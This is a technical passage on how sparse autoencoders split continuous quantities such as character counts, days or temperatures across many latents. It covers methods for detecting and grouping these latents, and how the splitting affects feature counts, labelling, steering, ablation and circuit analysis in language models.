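If many latents tile one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions should be close together. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found few latents with a very similar neighbour. In some autoencoders, 10 to 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one of these that they examined, the neighbours were all dead, with no activations across more than 250 million tokens. Many of the surviving latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether training had begun to tile a manifold with these pairs and then eliminated one latent from each.

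An autoencoder trained on the image model Inception-v1 had many more near neighbours, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage. The test is also weak for manifolds with many dimensions. Among 10,000 random directions on a sphere in seven dimensions, a typical one is about 16 degrees from its nearest neighbour, a cosine of only 0.96.

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes gives more direct evidence. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) challenges the common view, summarised in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), that larger dictionaries often add narrower versions of existing latents instead of new concepts. Peng and colleagues compared TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the decoder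 directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. The larger autoencoders had a similar number of broad latents plus a longer tail of narrow ones. When Peng and colleagues instead divided the same data into clusters, which is the purest form of tiling, all the clusters shrank as their number increased.

This is good evidence that larger dictionaries do not simply subdivide everything. But Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, so matching directions could be about 45 degrees apart. A latent covering a wide range could therefore match one covering a narrower range on the same curve. A latent whose range shrank would be less likely to count as a match when they compared activations, and 60 to 66 per cent of latents persisted by that measure.

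We can also infer little from persistence about the latents that a larger dictionary adds. In the allocation model, common features keep their latents at every dictionary size in both regimes. The added latents represent rare features in one regime and narrower tiles in the other, and a long tail of narrow latents could contain either.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a way to examine the additional latents. The researchers inserted latents from a GPT-2 autoencoder with 1,536 latents, one at a time, into one with 768. Latents unlike any in the smaller dictionary, which the researchers called novel, tended to lower the reconstruction error. More similar latents tended to raise it, because the combined autoencoder then represented the same information twice. Larger dictionaries contained both kinds, so they add information that smaller ones miss.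 However, a latent that tiles part of a manifold the smaller dictionary covers badly would also lower the error, so a novel latent need not be a new feature.

### Counting groups instead of latents

To correct a count for tiling, one can group the latents that represent the same manifold and count each group once. If a dictionary has A latents that ever fire, and group g contains n_g of them, the corrected count is

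A − Σ(n_g − 1)

A latent that represents a feature by itself is a group of one, so it doesn't lower the total. The ten character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku would count as one feature, which would lower the total by nine.

Counting each latent as a feature could overstate the number of features by a factor of more than ten in the artificial benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues, which had 48 manifolds and autoencoders with 512 latents.

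A researcher can estimate the number of groups without grouping the entire dictionary. They can draw latents at random, find the group of each, give each latent a weight of one divided by the size of its group, and multiply the average weight by A. In the 100-million-latent simulation, about 97 of every 100 latents drawn would belong to the manifold and have a weight close to zero, and the other three would have a weight of 1, so the estimate would be about 3 million.

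The result depends on how well the latents are grouped. Bhalla and colleagues group them by how they fire together, which they call "possible but unreliable" because latents that respond to a mixture of values obscure the pattern. Several other effects make the number of latents differ from the number of features.

| Effect | Example | Latent count compared with features |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Latents that never fire | Too high |
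| Opposed pairs | Two latents for the two halves of one line | Too high |
| Composed latents | Nine latents for every pairing of three colours and three shapes | Too high |
| Mixed latents | One latent for both mathematical transforms and the *Transformers* franchise | Too low |

Composed latents do not fit into separate groups, because a latent for "blue square" belongs with both the other blue latents and the other square ones. Mixed latents require a correction in the opposite direction. Peng and colleagues found the mixed "transform" latent in a dictionary of 4,096 latents, while their largest dictionary had separate latents for its different meanings. A larger dictionary could therefore reduce the error from mixed latents while increasing the number of tiles.

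With artificial data, researchers can check a count against known features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a benchmark with 16,384 features and a measure called uniqueness. For each latent, they find the true feature whose direction is most similar, then divide the number of distinct features by the number of latents. A uniqueness of 0.75 in a dictionary of 4,096 latents would mean that the latents match 3,072 different features. But every latent has a most similar feature, even if the match is poor, so the number of distinct features is an upper limit on how many the autoencoder has learned.

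That limit can be far too high. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders with 3,200 latents explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance in data with 3,200 true features, but recovered almost none of those features. Keeping latents active does not guarantee recovery either. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) found relatively poor recovery on SynthSAEBench in an autoencoder with only two dead latents.

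Each SynthSAEBench feature has a single direction, so the benchmark cannot measure how many latents a curve takes from rare features. A direct test of the allocation model would need data containing both common manifolds and thousands of rare features, with the manifolds' radius varied by a controlled amount.

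## Detecting a split quantity in a trained autoencoder

An analyst who suspects that an autoencoder has split a quantity can compare decoder directions without running any text through the model. Measuring tuning curves requires text in which the quantity's value is known, and measuring co-activation requires a large sample of text. The test that takes the most compute is to alter the language model's activations and measure the effect on its predictions. No single test is enough, because each one gives the same result for at least two different arrangements of latents.

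### Decoder directions

The cosine between two random directions in an n-dimensional space averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Activation vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, so the standard deviation is about 0.016. Among 32,768 random directions, a typical direction's nearest neighbour has a cosine of only about 0.06 with it. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, although the two directions are 73 degrees apart.

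Michaud and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour cosines between decoder directions in the Gemma Scope autoencoders were well above the level for random directions. This can happen if the activations vary mostly within a smaller subspace. For example, if the decoder directions were random within a 100-dimensional subspace, their cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1. The cosines of other pairs in the same dictionary are therefore a better baseline than 1/√n, the standard deviation for random directions in the full n-dimensional space.

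A very high cosine similarity between decoder directions can also be an artifact of training. Michaud and colleagues examined very close neighbours in one Gemma Scope autoencoder and found that all of them were dead, meaning they never fired. An analyst should therefore discard dead latents before comparing directions. Even among active latents, decoder cosine cannot distinguish duplicates from narrow tiles.

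Nor does a high cosine prove that a group of latents shares one direction. Suppose three latents tile a short arc, with decoder directions at −15, 0 and 15 degrees. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.966, and the outer two have a cosine of 0.866. They look like slightly noisy copies of the middle direction, which accounts for

(1 + 2 cos² 15°)/3 = 95.5 per cent

of their total squared length. But their components along that direction are 0.966, 1 and 0.966, which are the same for the lowest and highest values. The components that distinguish low from high are perpendicular to it. They are −0.259, 0 and 0.259, and they hold the other 4.5 per cent.

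If the analyst runs PCA on these three directions without first subtracting their mean, the first component is the middle direction, which accounts for 95.5 per cent of the total squared length. Subtracting the mean first makes the perpendicular direction the first component, with 99.4 per cent of the variance.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found this pattern in real autoencoders. They grouped the latents of autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles in the correct order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components because the first was an intensity direction, so an analyst who looked only at the first component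 would have missed them.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents with nearly parallel decoder directions can have exactly opposite effects on the model's output. This happens if later layers respond only to the component in which the two directions differ. In the three-latent example, the outer latents would then push the output in opposite directions and the middle one would have no effect. The proof assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation vector.

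A low cosine between two latents' decoder directions does not rule out a split. If four latents split a circle evenly, each one's direction is at right angles to its neighbours', and so are the directions of two latents that together capture a plane. Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosines between the decoder directions of their character-count latents are positive for near neighbours, negative for latents farther apart, and positive again beyond that. They call this pattern ringing and attribute it to fitting a highly curved line into a few dimensions.

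Comparing encoder rows takes just as little compute. If two latents have the same row and bias, they fire on the same inputs with the same strength. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a single latent whose decoder direction is the sum of theirs could replace such a pair, giving the same reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty.

Merging the two latents always lowers an L0 penalty. Under an L1 penalty, the merger replaces two activations of size f with one of size 2f cos(δ/2), where δ is the angle between the decoder directions. For exact duplicates, δ = 0, so merging them doesn't lower the penalty and both can remain.

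Nested latents on a line can also have the same encoder row and differ only in their biases or thresholds. Tiles have encoder rows that point in different directions, and the two latents in an opposed pair have rows that point in opposite directions.

### Tuning curves

To plot tuning curves, an analyst needs inputs with known values of the quantity. The analyst can rank latents by the variance of their mean activation across those values, as T-Tech did to find position latents in open autoencoders.

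Some of this variance is noise. Even if a latent is unrelated to the quantity, its means over r inputs per value will vary by about σ²/r, where σ² is the variance of its activation. Rare latents with strong activations are the main problem. A latent that fires on one input in 1,000 with an activation of 10 has σ² of about 0.1, so with 20 inputs per value, the variance of its means is about 0.005. This is only slightly below the 0.0064 for a real tile with a mean of 0.2 over a fifth of the range and zero elsewhere. With 1,000 inputs per value, the noise falls to 0.0001. Ranking latents on half of the data and plotting them on the other half also reveals most false positives.

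A latent's mean activation depends on both how often it fires and how strongly. A mean of 0.5 could come from a latent that is always active at 0.5, or from one that is active at 1 on half of the inputs. Since a band is defined by where a latent is active, it helps to also plot the fraction of inputs that activate the latent.

Even a clear band does not show that a latent represents the quantity. Bhalla and colleagues gave their model temperatures using only one template, "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", so a latent for the number 60 and a latent for mild weather could have the same tuning curve. Repeating the test in Celsius would separate them, because the latent for mild weather would peak near 16 while the latent for the number would still peak at 60. The number latent might also peak at 60 for ages and prices.

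Testing intermediate values helps distinguish a continuous quantity from a set of ordered categories. Engels and colleagues found that the seven days of the week mostly formed separate clusters around the circle. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day and the late version closer to the next, much as Olah had suggested for midnight on Tuesday. If one latent's activation also falls gradually across such phrases as its neighbour's rises, the two are more likely to cover adjacent ranges of one quantity than to detect separate days.

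Bhalla and colleagues also measure how local a latent is without using the order of the values. They divide the average distance between the points that activate the latent by the average distance between all points on the manifold. For a circle with 24 equal tiles, each tile would score about 0.07, while a latent covering half the circle would score 0.73. This measure fails for latents that respond to several separate bands of values. For example, a latent that fires for one year in every ten responds to specific values, but the points that activate it are spread along the whole curve.

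### Co-activation

Decoder cosine does not determine how often two latents fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two cases. In the first, a quantity lies on a ray, with one latent representing intensities up to 2 and another representing those above 2. Their decoder directions are identical, but the latents never fire together. In the second, two latents with perpendicular decoder directions always fire together. The autoencoder reconstructs its inputs exactly in both cases.

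The proof assigns the activations directly instead of computing them with an encoder, and none of the common encoders could divide a ray this way without reconstruction error. The result shows that cosine similarity and co-activation must be measured separately, but it is not evidence that bands on a ray occur in practice.

Bhalla and colleagues analyse co-activation with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They reduce each latent to a variable sᵢ, which is +1 if the latent is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of active and inactive latents a probability proportional to

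exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together once the model has taken every other latent into account. It is negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if neither gives any further information about the other.

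In a group of latents that represents one manifold, the signs of the couplings indicate how it does so:

- *Subspace capture.* The group is small and its couplings are mostly positive, because the same latents are active for every value.
- *Separate tiles.* The group is larger and its couplings are mostly negative, because a latent for one region is off in the others.
- *Dilution.* The group is large and the signs are mixed, because several latents cover each region together.

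They classify a group by the average sign of its couplings, which lies between −1 and 1, but they don't specify a cut-off for how far from zero it must be. Suppose ten tiles lie in a row, with positive couplings between neighbours and negative ones between all other pairs. Nine of the 45 couplings are then positive, so the average is −0.6. The group counts as separate tiles with a cut-off of 0.5, but as dilution with a cut-off of 0.7. The character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku overlap in roughly this way, so their classification might also depend on the cut-off.

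The sign of a coupling can also depend on the text. For two latents considered alone, the coupling is

J = ¼ ln(P(both active) × P(neither active) / (P(only the first active) × P(only the second active)))

Suppose two tiles each cover 40 per cent of a quantity's values and overlap on 10 per cent. The table compares text where the quantity is present on every token with text where it is present on 1 per cent of tokens.

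| Quantity present on | Both active | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.27 |
| 1 per cent of tokens | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.993 | +1.18 |

In ordinary text, the tiles have a positive coupling because both are off whenever the quantity is absent. A full Ising model could attribute part of this to other latents that signal the quantity's presence, if the dictionary contains any. For tiles that never overlap, the lack of coincidences is weak evidence that they exclude each other, because two independent latents that are each active on 0.4 per cent of tokens would coincide only about 1.6 times in 100,000 tokens. Text in which the quantity is always present gives a much clearer result in both cases.

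Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of whether two latents belong together. They took three manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B (colours, days and temperature) and used labelled data to choose the three most relevant latents for each. A good measure should give high scores within each set of three and low scores between sets. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active when the other is) separated the sets most clearly. Pointwise mutual information, which compares the rate at which two latents are both active to the rate expected by chance, separated them less clearly. Decoder cosine and the correlation between activation strengths failed to separate them.

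This comparison is very small, since nine latents make only 36 pairs, and only nine of those pairs are within a set. Temperature is the only open-ended quantity with a single order, because days form a cycle and colours form a surface. The result shows that decoder cosine can fail, but not how often it would fail across a dictionary.

It is also compatible with the success of Engels and colleagues, who did use decoder cosine. The simplest version of their method links every pair of latents whose cosine exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a group. If seven latents are spaced 15 degrees apart, the first and last are at right angles, but a chain of neighbours with cosines of 0.966 joins them. The three latents that Bhalla and colleagues chose for each manifold did not have to be neighbours. Three latents spaced evenly around a circle, for example, have cosines of −0.5 with one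 another, and without the latents between them, no chain joins them.

Decoder cosine is therefore useful for finding the neighbours of a known tile if the tiles are close together. A threshold of 0.7 would link neighbouring tiles if eight were spaced evenly around a circle, but not if there were only seven. Decoder cosine is much less useful for deciding whether two distant latents belong to the same manifold.

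Researchers can also use co-activation to find groups without labels. Bhalla and colleagues divided latents into groups with strong positive or negative couplings, then checked whether each group's activations varied mainly in a few dimensions. In a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents, this recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

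### Copies for different contexts

Two latents with similar decoder directions that rarely fire together may be tiles, or they may represent the same property in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call "feature sharding". For example, one latent might represent colour in descriptions of clothing and another in descriptions of buildings. An autoencoder can do this without increasing the number of active latents, because only one copy fires at a time.

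The worked example is a pair of latents from a TopK autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The cosine between their decoder directions is 0.74, but between their encoder rows it is only 0.21. In the sample, one fired 316 times and the other 57 times, and both fired on seven tokens.

To compare the two latents' effects, Zhang and Wang added equal amounts of each decoder direction to the model's activations at places where neither latent was active. Both additions raised the score of the same chosen next token on most of the 18 prompts, by averages of 0.56 and 0.61. The two sets of changes had a cosine of 0.94, so the latents' effects were more alike than their decoder directions. This is good evidence of a shared effect in one selected pair, but the experiment used a single family of prompts, so it does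 not show that the two latents are interchangeable elsewhere.

Zhang and Wang also looked at pairs of latents with similar decoder directions across many autoencoders. On average, 21.5 per cent of these pairs fired at largely separate positions, and these could include tiles as well as copies. In another 15.3 per cent, one latent fired mostly where the other also did. Zhang and Wang interpret these pairs as feature absorption, but they could also include nested latents. Neither figure can be used to count split quantities without tuning curves.

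Comparing dictionaries has the same limitation. Suvorikova and colleagues consider a latent in one autoencoder that a second autoencoder replaces with several latents. The replacements share the same decoder direction, but each is active on a separate part of the inputs. They measure the similarity of two activation patterns by dividing the average product of the activations by the square root of the product of their mean squares. Each replacement's similarity to the original is then √q, where q is its share of the original's mean squared activation. Four replacements with equal shares each score 0.5, so a search for matches above 0.7 would miss them all. The formula is the same whether the replacements divide the inputs by value or by context.

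### A merge test

If a group of latents only represents different amounts of one direction, replacing the whole group with that direction should leave the language model's predictions almost unchanged. If the latents tile a curve, it should not. Let g(x) be everything that the group adds to the reconstruction:

g(x) = Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

The test replaces the activation vector x with

x − g(x) + Pg(x)

where P projects the group's contribution onto the single direction that preserves most of its squared length. The analyst then repeats the test with a plane and, if necessary, with larger subspaces. Everything outside the group stays the same, including the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

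Reconstruction error alone can be misleading here. If the three tiles at −15, 0 and 15 degrees are used equally, merging them into one direction keeps 95.5 per cent of their squared length. The two latents in Zhang and Wang's example would keep only 87 per cent. The tiles therefore seem easier to merge, but merging them makes the lowest and highest values identical. A plane reconstructs all three tiles exactly.

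The language model's loss is a better measure, but it needs a suitable baseline. If the analyst simply deleted the group, the model would lose both the value of the quantity and the fact that it is present. One direction could then restore the second and appear successful. It is better to replace g(x) with its average over the inputs that activate the group, which preserves presence but removes the value. Let L be the model's original loss on those inputs, L₀ its loss with this average, and L₁ its loss after merging. The share of the group's effect that survives is

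(L₀ − L₁)/(L₀ − L)

Suppose L is 2.0 and L₀ is 2.8. If one direction gives a loss of 2.7 and a plane gives 2.02, the direction preserves an eighth of the effect and the plane preserves nearly all of it. That would be strong evidence of a curve. If one direction gave 2.02, the latents could be duplicates, nested latents, an opposed pair or copies for different contexts. One direction can capture an opposed pair because the projection can be negative, even though a single latent's activation cannot.

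An analyst should also measure the loss on predictions that depend on the quantity, because an average over all tokens can hide the effect of merging. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the character-count subspace, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. If line breaks made up 2 per cent of the tokens and merging raised their loss by 1, the average loss would rise by only 0.02.

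The test is uninformative if L₀ is close to L, because the model may not use the quantity on those inputs or may have the same information elsewhere. Engels and colleagues dealt with the second possibility in their interventions by replacing the rest of the activation vector with its average, so that the model could not use other copies of the information.

Their experiments on Mistral 7B come close to the second stage of the merge test. They asked the model questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" and used a group of latents from a layer 8 autoencoder to find the plane containing the weekday circle. They then moved the activation to a different day's position within that plane. On average, this made the model's raw score for the new day's answer 2.01 higher than its score for the original answer. A plane fitted directly to the model's activations at that layer gave a difference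 of 2.58.

When Engels and colleagues used the same two planes at layer 6, the one from the autoencoder gave a lead of 2.32, while the one fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. The plane found from the group of latents is therefore one that the model uses at more than one layer. They did not try replacing the group with a single direction, so the experiment supports the plane but does not measure how much of the effect one direction would have preserved.

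### Telling the arrangements apart

Tiles and context-specific copies are the easiest to confuse, because in both cases the latents can have similar decoder directions and rarely fire together. Plotting tuning curves within one context at a time distinguishes them. Tiles still divide the range, while with copies, one latent covers the range in that context and the others are mostly inactive.

A dictionary can also combine the two. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, some character-count latents share a band but respond differently to line width. The table describes each arrangement on its own, with nested latents and opposed pairs on a straight line.

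| Arrangement | Decoder cosine | Tuning curves | Co-activation | Merging into one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles on a curve | High for close neighbours, low or negative for distant tiles | Each latent has its own band | Neighbours may overlap, distant tiles do not | Loses the value |
| Nested latents | Near 1 | Latents switch on at successive thresholds and stay on | A latent with a higher threshold fires only when those with lower thresholds do | Preserves the value |
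| Opposed pair | Near −1 | One latent covers low values and the other high values | Rarely or never together | Preserves the value if the coefficient can be negative |
| Duplicates | Near 1 | The same range and shape | Almost always together | Preserves the value |
| Context-specific copies | High | The same range, but in different contexts | Rarely together | Mostly preserves the value, but loses any difference between contexts |

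## Errors from reading latents one at a time, and ways to avoid them

When a sparse autoencoder splits a quantity into ranges, each latent represents only part of that quantity. An analyst who treats one latent as the complete feature can mislabel it, miss the quantity at most of its values, or fail to change the quantity by steering. Working with the whole group of latents avoids most of these errors. Some newer designs try to prevent the split by giving each quantity a single multidimensional unit.

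### Labels

Researchers often label latents automatically by showing a language model the excerpts in which a latent is most active and asking what the excerpts have in common. This works poorly for latents that track character counts because nothing in an excerpt states the count. Words that end at character 62 of a line have no meaning in common, so the label may describe a topic or a type of word that happens to recur.

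T-Tech found that automatic descriptions of position latents often sounded plausible but did not match the latents' tuning curves. It gave no count, so the comparison does not establish how common the error is.

People have the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could not tell the latents apart by reading the text that activated them. They saw the differences only when they tested the latents on text with known line widths.

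A latent's label should name the quantity, the range and the kind of text it was measured on, such as "35 to 55 characters since the last line break, in wrapped prose". Testing on a line of 150 characters can distinguish this latent from a detector of medium-length lines. The latent is active between characters 35 and 55 of that line, whereas the detector should not be active anywhere on it.

### Inactive latents

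On a 150-character line, a latent active from 35 to 55 covers about 13 per cent of positions. If we used it to test whether the model represents position, it would miss the other 87 per cent. Even with no false positives, its F1 score would be only 0.24. Adding the neighbouring latent, active from 45 to 65, raises coverage only to 20 per cent because the two bands overlap. If the latent is inactive, the position is probably outside its band, but the model may still represent that position precisely.

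It is safer to treat the quantity as present when any latent in the group is active than to rely on one latent, but this combines their false positives. If ten latents are each wrongly active on 0.1 per cent of tokens, with no overlap, the group is wrongly active on 1 per cent. Requiring the group's combined contribution to exceed a minimum length would remove the weak false positives.

A latent can also turn off when only the context changes. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) built 200 sequences of phrases by adding up to five compatible adjectives to a noun. The changes in the set of active latents did not match human judgements of how much the concept had changed. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, for example, so the latents active on "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" is added. An analyst should therefore check that a group of latents covers the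 quantity in several contexts, even if its bands cover the whole range in one context.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. A common method adds a multiple of one latent's decoder direction. This increases the quantity's intensity as intended if the activations represent it along a ray, but if they represent it along a curve, it mainly lengthens the activation in the direction of one part of that curve.

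Suppose a quantity lies on a circle of radius 1 and its current value is at 0 degrees. An analyst tries to move it to 30 degrees by adding the decoder direction of the latent centred there.

| Amount added | Resulting angle | Resulting length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9° | 1.45 |
| 1 | 15.0° | 1.93 |
| 2 | 20.1° | 2.91 |
| 10 | 27.4° | 10.88 |

The angle approaches 30 degrees but never reaches it, and the vector leaves the circle immediately. If the current value is already at the centre of the tile, only the vector's length changes. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with individual latents is often ineffective or unreliable.

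To change the value, the analyst has to remove the old one as well as add the new one. Gurnee and colleagues did this by subtracting the mean vector for one character count and adding the mean vector for another. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between centroids, which are the average vectors for particular values or ranges, and the model's word choices changed smoothly.

A straight path between centroids stays close to the curve only if the centroids are near each other. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint between neighbouring days is 90 per cent of the radius from the centre, compared with 22 per cent for days three steps apart.

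In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activations from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the intermediate days in order, whereas along the straight line, probability jumped between days that were not adjacent. In some tasks, near the middle of the line, unrelated words became more likely than any possible answer.

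They also measured how well distances between activations predicted distances between the model's output distributions. The table gives the correlations for four tasks.

| Quantity | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Straight-line distance did worst for ages, although Bhalla and colleagues had listed ages as forming a line in the same model. The two studies used different prompts and layers, but the result is a reason not to assume that an ordered quantity lies along a straight direction.

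*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model whose predictions should follow a distribution with a given mean. Moving in a straight line between centroids took the predictions far from any distribution with the intended spread, while following a fitted curve kept them much closer to one.

Steering towards a position may also work better for features in general. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own centroid. In each setting, 250 centroids or latents were sampled at random, and a language model rated the steered text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The centroids scored higher than individual latents in most settings. This is only indirect evidence about split quantities, because the samples were not chosen to represent continuous quantities.

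### Ablation

Ablation means removing something from a model's activations to see whether the model needs it. Ablating one range-specific latent has no effect when the quantity is outside that latent's range, so averaging the effect over all the quantity's values can make a quantity the model relies on seem unimportant.

Within the range where a latent is active, removing it can change the represented value instead of erasing it. Suppose a value on a circle of radius 1 lies halfway between two latents' decoder directions, which are 30 degrees apart. Each latent has an activation of about 0.52. Removing one leaves a vector about half as long, pointing 15 degrees away from the original. The model may then behave as if the quantity had a different value.

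Removing the subspace spanned by the whole group avoids both problems, but other features may partly lie in the same subspace. Gurnee and colleagues worried less about this for the character count because it is present on almost every token, which makes it harder for other features to share its directions.

### Circuits and the "complexity tax"

Gurnee and colleagues began with an attribution graph, a diagram of how latents influence one another and the model's prediction on one prompt. One attention head compares the current character count with the line width. In an early graph, its strongest inputs were a latent for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and a latent for a current count of 35 to 50.

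Taken literally, this describes a rule about two particular ranges. On text with longer lines, other latents would be active instead, so one mechanism would look like several. If each of the two quantities had ten latents, a full description could involve 100 pairs of latents. The geometric description involves only one operation, in which the head rotates the count curve.

Gurnee and colleagues call this extra difficulty a "complexity tax". The description in terms of latents may be correct, but it has many more parts than it needs. This also happens when the model decides whether the next word fits on the line. Separate latents respond to different combinations of word length and characters remaining, but the two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary gave a randomly chosen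 line break a higher score than a randomly chosen non-break 91 per cent of the time.

An analyst can reduce the complexity that splitting adds by merging each group of related latents into one node and comparing graphs for prompts with different values of the quantity. Describing the full geometry takes more work and requires knowing which quantity to measure. Gurnee and colleagues relied on latents alone for the more semantic parts of the task.

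### Differences between training runs

Two training runs can cover the same curve equally well with different latents. If eight latents are evenly spaced around a circle whose points are equally common, rotating all of them by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged. After a rotation of 22.5 degrees, each latent lies halfway between two of the original ones, and its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with each of them. If the latents' active ranges meet without overlapping, a rotated latent and either of those two originals are both active on only a third of the values where at least one of them is active.

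Comparing individual latents could therefore make an autoencoder seem unstable even when both runs represent the circle equally well. Bhalla and colleagues think this explains some of the reported variation between runs. Comparing the subspaces that two groups of latents span, or the reconstructions they produce, would avoid the problem.

However, the character-count bands that Gurnee and colleagues found barely changed with dictionary size, perhaps because the start of the line fixes their positions. Both accounts could be right if autoencoders divide closed curves such as circles, which have no starting point, less consistently than open ones. Training several autoencoders on one curve of each kind would test this.

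### Are tiles a failure?

Gurnee and colleagues make a strong case that tiles are useful. They first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They did not know to distinguish line width from character count, or that the model represents line width only on line-break tokens. They also started with one-dimensional probes, which were poorly suited to a curve. Using the latents, they found the right quantities and the attention heads that compare them.

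They also argue that tiling doesn't have to lose information. The activations of the ten latents describe the character count completely, apart from reconstruction error, so the latents work as local coordinates on the curve. An autoencoder can find such coordinates without labels, even for concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale.

Bhalla and colleagues accept that an autoencoder with low reconstruction error must preserve the geometry, but they argue that individual latents hide it, so researchers should interpret groups of latents instead. Because many of their latents overlapped or had mixed responses, they describe grouping latents after training as "a workaround, not a solution".

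Latents made good coordinates in one paper, which studied ten with clear bands, but not in the other, which studied a large and redundant group. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the latents with a curve once they understood the quantity, and they call their study "an existence proof more than a general recipe". Individual latents are therefore useful for discovering a quantity, but a claim about how the model represents or uses it should be based on the whole group.

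### Reading a value from a group

The simplest way to read a value from a group is to average the centres of the bands, giving more weight to latents with higher activations. If latent i has activation fᵢ and its band has centre cᵢ, the estimate is

Σfᵢcᵢ / Σfᵢ

Take the latents for 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, whose bands have centres at 45 and 55. If their activations are 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is

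(0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 55)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 47

This method is exact if the centres are evenly spaced and each activation falls linearly from 1 at its latent's centre to 0 at the neighbouring centres. Real tuning curves are rounder, so the estimate is usually approximate. The table shows how it can fail badly.

| Problem | Activations | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group is missing the latent centred at 35 | 0.2 at 45 | 45 | 37 |
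| One latent's activations are on a scale five times larger | 0.8 at 45, 1.0 at 55 | 50.6 | 47 |
| Two latents cover the same band | 0.5 at 45, 0.5 at 45, 0.5 at 55 | 48.3 | 50 |
| The quantity is circular | Equal for Monday (1) and Sunday (7) | 4, or Thursday | Midnight between Sunday and Monday |
| The input contains two values | Equal at 25 and 85 | 55 | 25 and 85 |
| The quantity is absent | 0.01 at 45 | 45 | None |

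Dividing each activation by the latent's maximum corrects for differences in scale, and requiring a minimum total activation prevents readings when the quantity is absent. For circular quantities, one can average directions instead of numbers. The method does not work for latents with several bands, such as those that activate for one year in every ten, because they have no single centre.

A better method is to sum the group's decoder contributions and find the nearest point on the curve of mean activations. This accounts for the direction of each latent and works for closed curves. Gurnee and colleagues describe the model's estimate of the character count in a similar way, and treat the length of the vector within the count subspace as a measure of confidence. However, fitting the curve requires text with known values. Both methods also need testing in contexts that the analyst did not use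 to choose the group, because different latents may be active there.

### Block-sparse featurizers

A block-sparse featurizer divides its latents into blocks and turns each block on or off as a whole. A block of size b has b decoder directions and a vector of b coordinates, z, which can be positive or negative. The length of z determines whether the block is active. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced three versions:

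- *Vanilla* keeps the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors and sets the others to zero.
- *Grassmannian* does the same, but keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding.
- *Group lasso* penalizes the sum of the blocks' lengths. It multiplies each z by 1 − θ/‖z‖, or by zero if that number is negative.

Grouping latents into blocks changes whether splitting a curve lowers the loss. Under an ordinary L1 penalty, points between two decoder directions incur a larger penalty, so adding a latent there can lower the loss. A block with two perpendicular directions can represent any point in their plane with a coordinate vector of the same length as the point, so adding more blocks would not lower the penalty. Under the top-k rule, an entire circle in that plane takes only one of the k places.

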